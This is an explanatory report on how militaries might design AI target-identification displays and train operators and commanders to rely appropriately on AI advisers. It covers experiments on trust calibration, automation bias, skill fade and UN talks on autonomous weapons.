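The aircraft is two minutes away and has still not answered the radio. The redesigned screen first shows only measurements: course, speed, altitude and an arrow marked "climbing". After the officer presses "hostile", "civilian" or "unsure", the screen shows the adviser's label, "Civilian airliner, 90 percent". It lists two sources below the label, a transponder code received four seconds earlier and a flight schedule from that morning, with a note that a military aircraft could imitate the code.

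The officer had pressed "hostile". Because the two answers differ, a second officer gets the same measurements, without the label or the first officer's answer, and has 20 seconds to judge. Meanwhile, the first officer makes another radio call.

| Element | Error it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Climbing" beside the altitude | Misreading the situation | Crowe recommended examining this after the *Vincennes* inquiry; not tested in these experiments |
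| First judgement before the label | Anchoring on a wrong label | Forcing designs reduced over-reliance among civilians, without a clear gain in overall accuracy |
| Calibrated confidence | Treating all labels alike | Mixed results, including no benefit in a vehicle-management task |
| Sources that open with a click | Accepting an unsupported answer | Improved reliance on language-model answers |
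| Age of each source | Relying on outdated data | Not tested in these experiments |
| Note on the imitated code, shown in full only when confidence is low | A one-sided case for the label | Reduced agreement with uncertain advice among civilians, but did not significantly improve accuracy |
| "No identification" instead of a weak guess | Following a guess | Not tested in these experiments |
| Short explanation that the officer can check against the track | Accepting or rejecting a label without knowing its basis | Helped in several operator studies; other explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong advice alike |
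| Second officer who has not seen the label | Clinging to a wrong first judgement | Raised accuracy in simulations with civilian data, but let more AI errors through |

The main risk is that pressing "hostile" makes the officer more attached to that answer. The screen should keep the first judgement private so that the officer can change it without backing down in front of the crew, although this also needs testing. If only 20 seconds remained, the design would have to drop the second officer and the clickable sources, but it could keep the altitude arrow, the label, its confidence and the age of its data.

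These effects may not add up when one screen combines the elements. The navy would need to compare the combined screen with one that shows only the label, using experienced officers and a mix of correct and incorrect labels. It should count wrongly accepted "hostile" and "civilian" labels separately, and also record how many correct labels officers rejected and how long they took to decide.

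## Training operators and commanders to work with an adviser

The officer's new screen helps only if the crew knows how to use it. The officer has to know which aircraft the adviser tends to mislabel, and a junior colleague who doubts a label has to know whether they may delay the shot. Armed forces can teach both, but most proposals for how to teach them are untested.

### Four kinds of training

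*General knowledge of AI* covers how such systems learn and why they fail. In *practice with one system*, operators work through many cases with their own adviser and learn after each one whether it was right. In *failure exercises*, instructors make the adviser fail on purpose, for example by feeding it a false transponder code. In *team training*, the team rehearses who checks the output, who may overrule it and how to raise doubts with the commander.

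| Training | Expectation it should change | Test that would show it worked | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A machine is either flawless or broken | Trainees predict an unfamiliar system's weak points better than untrained people do | Raised civilians' self-rated knowledge |
| Practice with one system | How often this adviser is wrong, and on which cases | Trainees accept less wrong advice without rejecting more right advice | Civilians learned simple failure patterns in a game |
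| Failure exercises | What a failure looks like and what to do next | Trainees catch a new kind of failure and still use the adviser when it works | A mild version did not help civilians handle failures |
| Team training | Someone else has already checked, or objecting is pointless | One junior member's doubt stops a wrong action in time | Practice in sharing information helped civilians; no test of who may overrule |

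All four tests measure what people do. A questionnaire about trust would be a poor substitute, since trust predicts reliance only weakly. Operators and commanders also have to repeat their practice with a system when a software update changes where the adviser fails.

### Thirty teams and a faulty pilot

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of training in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, a study funded by the US Office of Naval Research. The 60 participants were civilians aged 18 to 33 from Arizona State University and the surrounding area. They worked in pairs as the navigator and photographer of a simulated drone. The researchers told them the pilot was a computer program, but it was actually a member of the research team following a script.

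Ten pairs received each kind of training. Participants were randomly assigned to be navigator or photographer, but the paper doesn't report whether pairs were also randomly assigned to a kind of training. The control group learned the basics. In *calibration training*, participants also learned that the pilot was "still in development" and prone to mistakes. During a practice mission, the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher prompted them to send the message again. In *coordination training*, the pilot shared or requested information after 20 seconds instead of 60, to get the others into the habit of passing information on early.

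The teams then flew five 40-minute missions. From the second mission on, the pilot sometimes misunderstood messages or set the wrong speed and altitude. In the last mission, the pilot flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. The equipment also failed at times, for instance when the photographer's flight data disappeared.

| Result | Calibration training | Coordination training |
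|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | No better than control | Better than control (*p* = 0.024) |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | No significant difference from control | Better than control (*p* = 0.007) |
| Trust in the pilot after the last mission | Higher than in both other groups | No significant difference from control |

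The teams that trusted the pilot most at the end were no better than the control group at dealing with its failures. Johnson and colleagues conclude that calibration training appeared to calibrate expectations, but they measured whether trust held steady. To measure whether it matched the pilot's reliability, they would have had to ask participants how often they expected the pilot to fail. A longer trust questionnaire also showed no significant effect.

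Coordination training gave people something to do when the pilot failed, which may be why it helped more than a warning. The evidence is limited, because each group had only ten teams and each team faced only three pilot failures. The pilot also differed from an adviser because only it could steer the drone, so the right response to most of its failures was to keep sending correct information until the pilot registered it. An analyst who brought that habit to target-recognition software might keep asking until it gave a different answer, when it would be better to reject the label and examine the picture.

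### Teaching people about AI in general

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. The 141 civilians who took it rated their knowledge of AI at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 for a control group of 133, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the lesson and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it. The paper suggests this was because both groups heard about AI's limitations.

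Briefly describing those limitations may therefore be enough to lower trust, even when people learn little else. Neither measure shows whether participants would catch more wrong answers.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes giving users plain summaries of how a model is likely to behave, because a benchmark score of 85 percent may mean little to them. For an analyst, such a summary might read "misses half of all vehicles under snow". The analyst would still need practice to recognise those conditions on a screen.

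No military trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned this kind of training. The West Point comparison did not, and the Air Force's DASH experiments compared crews with software rather than comparing ways to prepare crews.

### Proposals from military researchers

McCarthy and colleagues surveyed 12 military experts in 2023 about what a simulated environment for studying human-AI teams should contain. The experts wanted surprises, more data than a team can easily handle, and time pressure that researchers can vary. They said teams should practise planning, carrying out the plan and reviewing it afterwards. Their suggested measures included how quickly and how well a team chooses a course of action, whether critical messages get lost among less important ones, and how often people go outside the chain of command.

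The experts disagreed about giving operators feedback on their performance while they work. Most favoured it, but a third of the responses were negative, and McCarthy and colleagues could not tell whether the objection was to the cost or the principle. Practice with one system depends on feedback, though instructors could give it in the review instead.

The survey report also reproduces a research agenda that the National Academies drew up for the Air Force. The agenda put the development of training content in the first five years and training to calibrate people's expectations in years six to ten. The armed forces have not waited for that research before adopting AI, and Maven already has 100,000 users.

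A proposal for *co-learning* would have the soldier and the AI learn from each other during an operation. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, combine four elements: adjustable autonomy for the AI, several layers of human control, feedback in both directions, and joint decisions in which each side states its confidence. In their model, the AI's authority changes at the rate

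0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared situation awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

The model's test case was an imaginary cyberattack against air defences in a coastal city, in which planners had to weigh the military advantage against harm to civilians. The starting values were 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for shared awareness and 0.35 for uncertainty, so the AI's authority initially rose at a rate of 0.18. For half an hour of simulated time, the human and the AI both became more competent. Then trust collapsed, the AI lost its authority, and the expected military advantage turned negative.

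Maathuis and Cools call the model effective, but they base this on a simulation with no human participants. Its results follow from their equations and starting values, and a real officer might keep trusting the AI long after the simulated one had stopped. They also cite an experiment with a search-and-rescue robot in which co-learning improved people's understanding of their partner without necessarily improving the team's performance.

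Drawing on their experience at the Army War College, Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to "break models in training" before using them for real plans, because they think planners must see a model fail to appreciate its limits. They also want staff to think about a problem before putting it to the AI, and to work without the AI whenever it starts to erode their understanding of the plan. This advice comes from wargames rather than a trial. The closest test is the calibration training, which did not help, but a slow reply is a much milder lesson than seeing a promising plan fail.

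Proposals for team training mostly concern authority. Madison and colleagues suggest a library of *team design patterns*, reusable templates for dividing a task between people and AI. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* argues that rules and training for specific scenarios should determine when the pilot has control and when the automation does. A headquarters could adopt a similar rule, such as allowing any analyst to put a target on hold for 30 minutes if its file is more than a year old. Analysts could then rehearse using the rule until it no longer feels like insubordination.

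### When training teaches blanket distrust

Instructors who want to fit many failures into one day have to make the adviser much less accurate than it normally is. Suppose the warship's adviser is right about 85 percent of aircraft in service but only 50 percent in the exercise. Suppose also that the officer is right about 80 percent in both, and that the two make errors independently. An officer who takes the exercise as typical will think the adviser has a 20 percent chance of being right when they disagree, but in service the chance is 59 percent. The officer will reject every label that contradicts his or her own judgement, so the adviser will not improve the officer's accuracy.

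A unit that counts only how often people follow wrong advice could mistake a general drop in acceptance for success. Suppose a course cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 40 to 20 percent, and of right advice from 80 to 60 percent. The trainees follow less wrong advice, but their *d′*, which measures how well they tell right advice from wrong, stays at 1.1.

Instructors can reduce the risk by telling trainees how often the adviser fails in normal use and by tying each staged failure to a condition that trainees can recognise. They can also end the exercise with a long run at normal reliability, so that trainees practise accepting good advice. These remedies are plausible but need testing too, because explaining errors can raise trust in a bad aid, as it did at Fort Sill.

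### When the unaided skill fades

Officers who always have an adviser get less practice at identifying aircraft themselves. If an officer's own accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, but the officer still accepted half of the right advice and a tenth of the wrong advice, joint accuracy would drop from 87.3 to 81.7 percent. The pair would then do worse than the adviser alone. If an enemy jammed the adviser's data, the ship would have to depend on an officer who is wrong about three aircraft in ten.

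The loss could be greater than that, because less skilled people may also be worse at spotting bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors made fewer errors than paid online participants when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that people without expertise tend to rely on AI more, especially as tasks become more complex. Tutors may also differ from online participants in motivation, so the comparison is only indirect evidence of what happens when one person's skill declines.

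Aviation has worried about the loss of skills for longer. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, lists degraded manual flying skills among the influences on aircraft upset, in which an airliner enters an unintended state, such as banking too steeply. Upsets are rare but leave little margin for recovery, much like the jamming of an AI adviser during an attack. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, expects controllers' skills to decline where tools take over interpreting the traffic. It recommends keeping controllers actively involved and training them to work with degraded tools.

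Wilcox and Metcalf also fear that routine use of AI will wear away the judgement officers build over a career. Their rule is to stop when understanding erodes, but people who have lost track of a plan may not notice. A fixed schedule, such as one shift a month without the adviser, doesn't depend on their noticing. A navy could test this by randomly assigning some crews to work such shifts. After six months, it would switch off every crew's adviser for a day and compare the accuracy of the two groups.

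### An exercise with known errors

Instructors need cases with known answers to measure the effect of this training. Suppose each officer classifies 120 aircraft as civilian or hostile. The adviser labels 90 correctly and 30 wrongly, in an order the officers can't predict.

| | Right advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 84 | 18 | 96 |
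| Officer B | 72 | 6 | 96 |

Both officers score 80 percent, but they need different training. Officer A follows 60 percent of the adviser's wrong labels and needs practice in catching them. Officer B rejects 20 percent of the adviser's correct labels, and an exercise in which the adviser often fails could lead Officer B to reject more of them.

How often people override an adviser can also be a misleading measure of how well they judge its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was wrong in 25 percent of cases and participants overrode it at a similar rate, 30.5 percent, but about two thirds of those overrides were of correct advice. Participants rejected 28 percent of the correct advice and only 39 percent of the wrong advice.

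The instructors should score false "hostile" and false "civilian" labels separately, and do the same for easy and difficult cases. They should add some dangerous aircraft that the adviser never flags, to count errors of omission, and a set of aircraft that officers identify without the adviser, to track the officers' own skill. Thirty wrong labels give only a rough result for one person. Officer A's true rate of following them could plausibly be from 42 to 75 percent, so a navy should judge a course by the pooled results of many officers.

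An adviser that is wrong a quarter of the time may keep people unusually alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A second test could therefore place three wrong labels among 300 during ordinary simulator work.

Commanders need a different test, because many see only what their staff brief to them. Instructors could base one proposed target on an old record and give a junior analyst a recent photograph showing a school there. They would record whether the analyst objects, whether the objection reaches the commander, and whether the commander stops the strike. If the analyst objects but the commander never hears of it, teaching the analyst more about AI would not solve the problem.

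To compare kinds of training, a force would randomly assign crews to each kind and run the exercise before the course, just after it and some months later, with new cases each time.

### International commitments

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to train personnel who use military AI or approve its use. These personnel should "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues.

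The declaration isn't legally binding. Its training provision covers commanders as well as operators, since commanders approve the use of these systems, but it doesn't specify a test, so a state could claim that a lecture was enough. The provision also mentions automation bias but not the opposite error of trusting a system too little, so a course that taught officers to reject all of a system's advice might appear to comply.

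In May 2025, a draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons called for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias as far as possible. A later draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. An adviser that only recommends targets to a person seems to fall outside that description, so even a treaty on these weapons might not cover the training of Maven's users.

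The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Turkey said the report's elements create no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and urged states to start in November.

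*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the November conference failed to launch negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both Russia and the United States. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but have not yet settled its content or legal status.
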